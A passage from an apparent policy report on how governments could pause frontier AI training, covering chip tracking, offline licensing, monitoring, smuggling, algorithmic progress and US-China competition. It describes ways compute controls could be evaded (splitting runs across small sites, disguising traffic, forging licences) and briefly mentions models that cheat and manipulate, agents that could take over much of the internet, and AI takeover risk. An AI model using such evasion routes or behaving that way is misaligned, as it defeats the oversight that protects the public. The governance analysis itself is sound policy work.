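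The bill was close to passing in December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, shows that its supporters had been trying since at least July to attach it to the annual defence bill. By December 9, the House's final version included it, and lawmakers were on track to pass the package within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) in The Business Times. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

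Chip companies have questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

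Nvidia's own products partly support Foster's account. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and may show which country the chips are in. A year later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Nvidia had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A rough location check therefore seems feasible, but one that a smuggler could not simply switch off would be harder. Barnett argues that governments need a check that is always on, resists tampering and stops the chip from working unless its location is verified.

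The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that the tracking feature could also become a way to attack the computers that use the chips. The risk would depend on the design, since a chip that only signs random numbers gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts commands from outside.

### Chips that need permission to run

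A government could pause training without entering a data centre if the chips needed regular permission to keep working. *Toward a Global Regime* calls this offline licensing. Each chip would count its operations against a budget. When the budget ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply until its owner entered a new licence. The owner could bring the licence on a memory stick if the data centre had no internet connection.

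Suppose each licence allowed a chip to perform 10^21 operations. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would use that up in about 29 days. If the regulator stopped issuing licences, every chip in constant use would stop within a month, after about two weeks on average. Smaller licences would make the pause take effect sooner, but a fault in the licensing office could then quickly shut down thousands of data centres.

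A simple counter cannot distinguish a training run from a chatbot answering questions, so refusing to renew any chip licences would stop both. To pause only training, the regulator could keep renewing licences for chips that inspectors had confirmed were serving customers.

*Toward a Global Regime* expected that manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. It notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to activate later. But it rates firmware licences as weak against tampering and says someone might forge them. A sealed counter in the hardware would be more secure but take longer to develop.

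Nvidia opposes any built-in way to disable its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. This concern is serious because someone who gained control of such a switch could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories.

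Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might not buy chips that the US government could turn off. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Offline licensing avoids part of the security problem because the chip does not have to respond to a remote command, but for the owner, a chip that stops when its licence expires is not very different from one with a kill switch.

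As written, the Chip Security Act would help officials find chips but not disable them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add such a mechanism, and a later law could require one.

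A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that monitors the chip's activity. Each intermediate result would come with a record of how many operations had gone into it. By the end of a training run, these records would give the total compute used to train the model, starting from its initial random weights. The hardware could halt the run before it exceeded the compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime* says this would need several years of research, and manufacturers would have to redesign their chips or retrofit existing ones.

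Similar hardware could encrypt a new model's weights so that the model would run only on approved chips until a regulator released the key. This is called model locking. It would help prevent theft or an early release, but the developer could still use the model internally.

### Limiting and monitoring what chips do

Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. The groups of chips that trained Llama 3 combined their results every few seconds, whereas sending one copy of the model over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take almost two hours. A regulator could therefore prevent large training runs by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, or the number of chips that could connect. Each group could still be large enough to run models for customers.

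Data centres could limit the connections between chips by using slower cables or separating groups of chips. *Toward a Global Regime* reports an estimate that these limits could be put into practice in less than a year. But it calls their long-term usefulness doubtful, because DeepMind researchers have trained models at about a hundredth of the usual connection speed with similar results. The limits would also slow other scientific work that uses large clusters, such as weather forecasting.

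A pause that allowed companies to keep serving customers would need a way to tell training from inference. The two usually look different from outside. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange data every few seconds, and their power use tends to rise and fall together. Chips that serve a chatbot work in many small groups, and their load depends on when users are awake. An inspector with access to the computers could learn more by rerunning a random sample of the recorded work on a trusted machine and checking that an approved model gives the same results.

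Newer training methods are harder to distinguish from inference. When a model learns from graded attempts, the chips spend much of their time producing the attempts, which is inference. Monitoring also has to catch updates to models already in use. An inspector should be able to see a process like Cursor's, but might miss a small adjustment to a few extra weights. Barnett says monitoring methods must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments before rival states could rely on them.

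If officials could not trust the monitoring, they could have companies switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also stop inference, so companies would bear the full cost of idle chips and customers would lose services. But inspectors can see that a building has been disconnected without special technology, so a government could use this method before the more sophisticated controls were ready.

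### Three designs for enforcing a pause

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (September 2025) proposes combining controls in the chips with registers, export rules and production limits. It was written by independent researchers and people at two AI-safety organisations, one of them the campaign group PauseAI. The paper compares the system to income tax, in which the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, a regulator would set the compute limit, the chips would stop at that limit, and inspectors would check the records.

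This design would be the fastest to use once it existed, because refusing licences would start a pause. It also depends most on hardware that nobody has built yet. The paper acknowledges that the technology and political support are not in place, and presents the design as something for governments and chipmakers to start preparing.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, is more useful for judging what a government could do now. It lists 35 measures and rates how ready the technology for each was in July 2025. Fifteen had no technological obstacles, 12 needed significant work, and eight lacked even a working prototype. The ready measures included inspecting data centres and protecting whistleblowers, but monitoring built into chips was not ready.

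The paper also examines a moratorium on making new AI chips. Officials would watch a few dozen advanced chip factories and would not need to know how existing chips were being used. Satellite images and electricity use would make it easy to verify that the factories had closed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think this could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted soon enough. That looks optimistic given Kaplan's statement, because if companies can make leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the chips they already own could train many more of them.

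In another of the paper's plans, governments act only after an AI system has caused serious harm. They would deal with the emergency, then strictly limit training compute, possibly by shutting off chips at first and allowing approved work later. They might also have to monitor inference, because dangerous models would already exist. They would need many of the same registers and inspections as in the other plans, but would have to set them up in a hurry.

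Barnett's 2026 paper, *The Closing Window*, describes a regime that puts less emphasis on chips and more on data centres. States would ban training above a compute limit, move large clusters to monitored sites, ensure that new chips went only to those sites, and restrict research that weakened the limit. They would not have to wait for better hardware, because they could switch off the power as a fallback, though this would be expensive.

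All three designs are meant to produce proof that would satisfy rival countries. A government that only wanted to stop a few companies on its own territory for six months would probably need much less proof, as it would when checking that a company had locked away a model.

### Untracked chips

A register covers only the chips that officials know about, and smugglers have moved many advanced chips to China despite US export controls. FDD Action (2026), which supports the Chip Security Act, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China this way in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

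Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Huang had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion. But on December 3, 2026, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His written statement added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

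If the chips cost about $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy 25,000 of them. A company with all of them in one data centre could perform the 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the threshold example in about six weeks, assuming the chip speed used in the earlier examples. Smuggled chips probably go to many buyers, few of whom would have enough for such a run. But the chips remain useful for years, and more keep arriving.

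Barnett proposes stronger action against smuggling, a search for existing stockpiles, and compulsory location checks in the next generation of chips. Satellite images and electricity records could help find large clusters missing from the register. These measures would still leave some older chips unaccounted for. That matters more for a long international pause than for a short one at the leading American companies, which buy most of their chips openly.

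### Training spread over many sites

Rules for large clusters depend on each large training run happening in one place. As connections between sites matter less, a company could split a run across several clusters, each of which might be too small to need monitoring. Companies have ordinary reasons to develop methods for training across sites, including a shortage of electricity at any one site, and they continue to publish research on them. Barnett expects this change to be difficult to reverse.

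Officials could respond by adding up all the chips a company owns or rents and applying the limit to the total. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, and requiring monitoring for smaller clusters. Internet providers could look for unusual traffic between sites, although a skilled group might be able to disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for secret projects.

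Each of these responses would affect more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A rule for clusters of 10,000 chips would cover a limited number of companies, while a rule for clusters of 100 would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. A secret training run spread over many sites would be hard to organise, because it would still need thousands of chips in total and staff at any site could report it.

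### Monitoring that misses things

An imperfect monitoring system can still catch a long training run, because it gets many chances. If each weekly check has a 30 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run, a ten-week run has about a 3 percent chance (0.7^10) of escaping all ten checks. This assumes that the checks are independent, and ten checks would be no better than one if the same flaw made the monitor miss the run every week.

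It therefore makes sense to combine methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. Power measurements might miss a run that an employee would report, for example, and a camera might catch someone altering a chip whose software seemed normal. Barnett recommends supporting electronic monitoring with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

False alarms are also a problem. If officials monitored 1,000 clusters and wrongly suspected 1 percent of them each week, they would have ten false alarms to investigate. They could handle that if an investigation meant asking for records or sending an inspector, but not if each alarm automatically shut down a data centre. Barnett considers monitoring failures easier to reverse than the spread of untracked chips, and while a failure was being fixed, officials could require any cluster they could not check to be switched off.

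## What keeps advancing during a pause, and what would a short one gain?

Much of AI progress would continue under a ban on large training runs. Researchers would keep finding methods that need less compute, factories would keep making chips, and existing models would help with the research. On a central estimate of how fast methods improve, after 90 days a company could match today's best model with about a third less compute. A pause of a few months would still give people time to test a model, repair its safeguards or investigate an accident. Holding back frontier AI capabilities for years would also require limits on research, and probably on chips.

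### What would continue

Suppose a government stops all frontier training runs and changes nothing else. The companies would keep their staff, chips and existing models. Researchers usually try an idea on small models before they risk an expensive run, and those experiments would remain legal. Companies might even run more of them, because the chips meant for the big runs would be available. The AI Futures Project's full pause would prevent this by reserving the chips for customers, but a limit on the size of training runs would not.

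Existing models would also become more useful without any change to their weights. Developers can let a model work on a problem for longer, which Barnett treats as a separate way to increase capability, and spare chips would make this cheaper. Engineers can also improve the software around a model, as Mirtaheri's team did by giving one records of earlier attempts.

Chip factories would keep running too, since customers need chips for inference as well as training. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the chips sold each quarter would supply about 1.6 times as much computing power after half a year as when the pause began.

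People and companies do all of this, with help from the models, so a government willing to accept the downsides could restrict any of it.

### How better methods weaken a compute limit

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the pace of algorithmic progress from 1,324 test scores of 179 models. Few models take the same tests, so the researchers put models and tests on one scale, on which a model gets half marks on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then described each model's capability as

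capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes by the same recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth each year.

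At that rate, 90 days of research bring a gain of 6^(90/365), or about 1.56-fold. The estimate is very uncertain. The plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year, depending on which Llama generation k is taken from. Barnett cites estimates between threefold and 60-fold. The table shows what this range means for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Time from now | Needed if methods improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
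|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Six months | 5.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Training a model with this capability in a month takes about 100,000 chips today, but after two years it would take about 11,000 at the slowest rate, 2,800 at the central one and 28 at the fastest. Inspectors could probably find a cluster of 11,000 or 2,800 chips, but they would have little hope of finding one of 28.

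A regulator can allow for this by setting the limit well below the amount of computation a dangerous model needs. If that amount is 10^26 operations and the limit is 10^25, the margin lasts about 25 months at the slowest rate, 15 months at the central rate and less than seven months at the fastest. After that, the regulator has to lower the limit, which subjects more companies and universities to it.

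This is why Barnett thinks governments could restrain AI for a few months with compute limits alone but would need to restrict research for anything longer. He also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government that closes a data centre still cannot make researchers forget a better method. He would aim the restrictions at work that makes general-purpose models more capable, and leave narrower research alone. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a rival's secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. Brookings had already asked in 2023 whether a moratorium would cover research that made powerful AI possible with less training.

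Methods might improve more slowly during a pause even without such restrictions. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large models, but say they lack the data to check this. If some improvements show their value only in very large runs, researchers who could not do such runs would miss them. It is therefore cautious for a regulator to assume that methods will keep improving at the historical rate, since the actual rate during a pause may be lower.

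### AI systems that do AI research

The historical rate could also be too low, because AI now does part of the research. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in autumn 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

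The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of an index built with Ho's method. It rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. An increase in the pace of progress therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

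AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two times to double the overall pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on methods and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. In a simple model in which both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so researchers' work has to increase four- to ninefold to reach that rate. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last. Allowing for that, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, and notes that Anthropic employees informally report about twelvefold.

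Barnett's upper estimate seems plausible given Cotra's figures. If methods normally improve sixfold a year, doubling their pace gives 6², or 36-fold, and tripling it gives 6³, or 216-fold. Over 90 days, methods would improve by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8 instead of 1.56. This is a rough extrapolation from one company and combines two uncertain numbers, but a regulator who planned for sixfold annual progress could easily leave too little margin.

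During a pause on training, today's models could still write code, look for errors and design experiments through inference alone, as Barnett warns, though someone would have to test many of the ideas in small training runs. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Human researchers are therefore still needed, so restrictions on their work would have some effect for now.

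The pause would also interrupt the process by which better models speed up the research. Without them, AI would help about as much as it does now, while new ideas became harder to find. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. A pause would therefore probably slow research gradually, unless companies found better ways to use existing models or ran many more copies of them.

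### Limiting the chips used for research

A regulator could slow research more directly by limiting the compute available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If companies moved enough idle training chips to research to double their research compute, methods would improve 2^0.45, or about 1.4, times as fast. A pause on large runs alone could therefore speed up the research that makes its compute limit less effective. If a regulator cut research compute to a tenth, methods would improve at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of the original rate. To make up the difference, a company would need about 6.6 times as much labour, counting the work of both people and AI systems.

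Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, while METR guesses 80 percent. He reasons that a company whose researchers became faster would also buy them more chips. He did not have METR's private evidence, and his result depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. The practical conclusion is much the same either way, because chips for experiments are important in both accounts.

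Officials would need to know how companies divide their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company allocates its compute. Such reports would help, but an outsider should verify them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

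### Compute overhang

Chips and methods that accumulate during a pause could produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the 2023 debate, in which this problem, called compute overhang, was one of the main objections to a simple six-month pause. Developers who move in small steps can find and fix problems in fairly weak models. After a long pause, they might go straight from a model they understand to a far more capable one.

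The possible jump grows quickly with the length of the pause. Suppose the number of usable chips grows as fast as sales, doubling every nine months, and methods improve sixfold a year. After 90 days, a company could put about twice as much effective compute into a training run, counting better methods as extra compute. After six months it could put in nearly four times as much, after a year 15 times, and after two years about 230 times.

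Companies may not use the whole hardware overhang at once. They might buy fewer chips during a pause if they could not train on them, and a large training run takes weeks or months even with plenty of hardware. A government can also lift the pause in stages, for example by letting the largest permitted run double every two months, with safety tests at each step. The government would then have to resist companies that wanted to use their new chips immediately. Stopping chip production would remove much of the overhang, but it would do far more harm to everyone else who needs chips.

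### When a pause gains real delay

The useful measure of a pause is how long it delays a dangerous capability. Ho's figures show leading models gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.30 units with training compute held fixed. As a rough estimate, a one-year freeze on the size of training runs would therefore leave leading models about 0.25 units, or five and a half months, behind where they would have been.

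| During a one-year pause | Delay just before it ends | Delay after companies resume |
|---|---|---|
| Run size frozen; research and chip production continue | About 5.5 months | Little, once companies have used the extra chips |
| Run size frozen and no extra chips; research continues | About 5.5 months | About 5.5 months |
| Run size frozen, no extra chips and no research | 12 months | About 12 months |

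The 5.5-month delay could be anywhere from one to ten months, because Ho and colleagues estimate the yearly gain from methods at between 0.1 and 0.5 units. If AI has since doubled that pace, the delay from freezing compute alone would be near the low end. The calculation also assumes that companies would otherwise have kept making their runs larger. In 2023, most participants in the debate thought a company would need more than six months to prepare its next big run, in which case a six-month pause might not have stopped anything.

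A pause that began just before models could do much of AI research would also gain more than one of the same length that began just after. During the earlier pause, methods would keep improving at roughly the old rate, while during the later one companies would have a very productive research tool throughout. Nobody knows exactly when models will reach that point.

Published estimates of what short waits would gain are modest. Gould and Bostock, for example, estimate that a 60-day wait after each much more capable model would gain four months. For a long stop, *Pause For Thought* tried extreme limits on compute in a forecasting tool that at the time predicted transformative AI for 2040. The limits pushed that date back to 2070 at the latest. Both dates now look far too late, but the exercise shows how much more a lasting limit on hardware might gain than a short wait.

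### What would people do with the time?

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can cheat, manipulate and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviours directly and test whether a remedy works.

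He also sees more urgency. He dates the sharp acceleration in AI to around the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's role in building its successors. After the Hugging Face incident, he worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR's staff were working inside Anthropic when he published this on September 12. The company was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. This supports his view that competition keeps companies from slowing down alone, but it also gives sceptics a reason to doubt him.

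Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. That is several times the delay Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. His plan includes stronger measures, but the waiting period alone would not provide that much time.

Some opponents think a pause would hurt safety research. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that earlier theorising without them had misled the field. A ban on new training runs would still leave safety researchers with today's models, which are far better subjects than those of 2023. They could also use AI to speed up their work, as capabilities researchers do. But after a year or two, they might be refining safety methods for models that no longer resembled the next generation, and Belrose's objection would be stronger.

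### Waiting for signs of danger

Some supporters would wait to pause development until just before the first really dangerous model. *Pause For Thought* calls this a surgical pause. Until then, researchers would keep getting better models to study, and the public would keep benefiting from them. If a pause can only last six months, that is probably the most valuable time for it.

The plan depends on recognising the moment, and recent experience is not encouraging. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Experts outside the companies had also expected a smaller speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the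 safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. People with good access to the same company can therefore disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared.

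Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their index could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. Detection usually took two or three months, about as long as Amodei's proposed waiting period. The method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations in which nothing had changed. An automatic pause based on this index would often stop work for no reason, so they suggest investigating further after an alarm.

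A regulator can allow for late detection by pausing at an earlier sign, such as a model that can do a certain share of research tasks. This would lead to more unnecessary pauses, which may be acceptable if each one is short and leaves existing models in use. They would be harder to justify if each one stopped the industry for a year.

### What the public would lose

Critics of a pause stress the benefits it would delay. Brookings pointed to drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and legal help. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* described work at the Cleveland Clinic on detecting strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and predicted that AI would reduce the cost of energy. It argued that existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and defective products could handle many problems as they arose.

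A ban on frontier training runs would leave most of these uses alone. Software that finds strokes in scans needs far less compute, and doctors and lawyers could keep using the general models they already have. The public would lose any improvements that require a more capable model. Existing law deals well with many ordinary harms because courts can compensate people injured by faulty products, but compensation would come too late for a pandemic or a loss of control.

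In August 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a more specific case against one. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) argues that defenders need the best models to find software flaws before attackers do, and that a pause would let attackers catch up. Sanders had also warned that AI was being used to create new viruses. Londoño replies that these viruses kill bacteria, including strains that had become resistant to a natural virus, and could lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections.

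Defenders would keep their current models during a pause on training and have more time to fix the flaws those models find. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, so a few extra months could help them more than a better tool for finding flaws. But if attackers ignored the pause and kept improving their models, the defenders' lead would shrink, and Londoño's objection would grow stronger each month. The virus research is a benefit, but it also shows that people can design working viruses with AI, so both Londoño and Sanders can reasonably cite it.

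Londoño also thinks, rightly, that companies should respond to the summer's accidents by building better test environments, but they could do that without a pause. The argument for a pause is that a company in a race may start testing its next model before it has finished repairing the system that failed with the last one.

The loss could be large if advanced AI fulfils its promise. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, reaching it six months later would mean about three million more deaths, or about 0.04 percent of the world's population. On that assumption, the pause would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more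 than 0.04 percentage points. If it didn't lower the risk at all, those lives would be lost for no gain in safety. The disagreement is largely about whether the extra time would make AI safer.

### Ninety days, six months or several years

In 90 days, an outside team could do about one investigation as thorough as METR's, which took eleven weeks. A company could also fix a particular fault, as Anthropic did in under three weeks with Fable 5. Methods would improve by perhaps 1.6 times, so a compute limit with a modest margin would still work. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. If that were right, 90 days would be a quarter of the remaining time. If superintelligence is ten years away, 90 days now would be worth much less.

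Six months would let a government organise inspections of the largest data centres and perhaps pass an emergency law. It would be too short for most ordinary regulations, and much too short for new chips with built-in controls. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than half on the central estimate, and by a factor of almost eight on the fastest. Brookings predicted that as the end approached, people would quarrel over whether to extend the pause or return to normal immediately. Companies would struggle to plan their hiring and investment. A government could reduce that uncertainty by announcing at the start what has to happen before training resumes, such as a particular test or a working inspection system.

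A pause of several years could give researchers the time Amodei wants, and engineers time to develop reliable monitoring. It would need limits on research, repeated cuts to the compute threshold and a plan for the accumulated chips. The public would wait much longer for new medicines. One participant in the 2023 debate warned that a long pause might become permanent, as some supposedly temporary bans have, or collapse and release the whole overhang at once. *Pause For Thought* estimates that AI has about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but that a century without it has more than a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster or steep decline. These are one person's guesses, but they explain how someone can fear AI and still want pauses to be short.

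A government could instead require a short pause after each large advance. Safety researchers would then have a new model to study each time, and the chips would have less time to accumulate. The pauses would have to get longer as models became more capable, because AI-assisted research could make more progress in the same number of days.

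## Would a pause hold if rival countries carried on?

The United States could probably pause frontier training for a few months without losing its lead over China. Chinese models trail American ones, and Chinese laboratories depend partly on American chips and models. A pause of several years would need China's agreement, and each country would need a way to check that the other had paused. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to talk about the risks of AI but had not agreed to limit its development.

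### The race argument

Many people accept that a government could stop its own companies but still oppose a pause because of China. If only American companies stop training new models, Chinese companies can keep going and eventually overtake them. China would then have the best AI for its economy and its armed forces. The world might be no safer from AI accidents, since someone would still build the dangerous systems, perhaps with less care.

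President Trump made this argument in September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). In November, he told a summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

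Amodei shares the fear behind the argument. In his September essay, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and called for the United States to keep its best chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. But he thinks American companies can slow down together without giving up the country's lead. He and Trump disagree mainly about how much the United States can slow down before it loses that lead.

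The race argument assumes that China is close enough to overtake the United States during a pause, and that Chinese companies would keep up their current pace after American ones stopped.

### How far behind are Chinese companies?

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies take about four to eight months to match a leading American model. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models trailed by "several months or more". He saw a clear American lead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks.

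Castillo and Chan Ho-him, reporting for the Associated Press, describe a closer race, with Chinese models that are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. Both accounts can be right, because a cheap model may match the best one at everyday tasks and still be months behind at the hardest ones. The size of the gap is also uncertain because companies in both countries can use models internally that outsiders have never tested.

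A shortage of chips explains much of the gap. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and that it "meaningfully lags only on compute". Its main weakness was that it could not make enough AI chips at home. Anthropic has an interest in this view, because it campaigns for tighter export controls. In a May 2026 paper on the competition with China, Anthropic described those controls as one of the main factors that would decide how close China was to the frontier in 2028. But Kyle Chan also found that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, were short of compute, and he blamed limited capital as well as export controls.

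An American pause would not by itself give Chinese companies more chips, since the export controls could stay in place. Smugglers would still bring some in, and over several years China's own factories would probably produce many more. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, export controls would protect a short pause better than a long one.

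*America First*, a newsletter post, goes further and argues that only one country can produce a frontier model. It asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Slowing down alone seems reasonable for a few months, but a lead of four to eight months would not cover a pause of several years.

### Would an American pause slow China too?

The AI Futures Project argues that a pause would hold even if rival countries carried on, because Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American companies. One way they benefit is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger model. This is cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. Chinese companies also use methods that American researchers discovered, and Chinese spies might steal the weights of unreleased models. If American companies stopped improving their models, there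 would be less to distil and less worth stealing.

The group therefore estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that Chinese companies, without new American models to learn from, would advance at a third to two thirds of the previous American pace. That pace is plausible because they have fewer chips and would have to solve more problems themselves, but nobody has observed it.

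Much of the slowdown in Chinese progress might also come late. A pause on training would leave today's American models on sale, and Chinese companies could keep distilling them. Those companies might approach the American level quite quickly and then struggle to pass it, because a model trained on another model's answers mostly learns what the other can already do. American research would also help them if companies kept publishing it.

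The table compares the two assumptions. It gives the lead in months of progress at the normal American pace and holds American capabilities constant.

| Length of American pause | If Chinese companies keep up that pace | If they need a year to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | US ahead by 1 to 5 months | US ahead by 3 to 6 months |
| Six months | Between 2 months behind and 2 months ahead | US ahead by 2 to 4 months |
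| One year | US behind by 4 to 8 months | Level |
| Two years | US behind by 16 to 20 months | US behind by 4 to 8 months |

A 90-day pause preserves an American lead in both cases. The race argument is much stronger against a one-year pause, and it is hard to answer for a two-year pause without an agreement. A real pause would probably set the United States back somewhat less than the table suggests, because American researchers would keep improving their methods unless the government restricted that research too.

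The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China seemed about to dominate. That would require good intelligence about Chinese models, and American companies would need weeks or months to finish new models of their own. Pausing now would also leave less time to pause later, when models might be more dangerous.

Poor security also weakens the race argument. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies cannot currently protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they raced to build a superhuman system, China might steal it soon after. A company that slowed its research while it improved its security might end up with a larger lead, because its rival could no longer copy the result.

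Even so, the group doesn't think the United States could make AI safe by slowing down on its own. In one illustration, it supposes that development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful domestic rules could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the country ahead of China. These numbers are guesses, but they show why the group thinks domestic limits could gain at most a year or so, and why it wants an international agreement that could last for years or decades.

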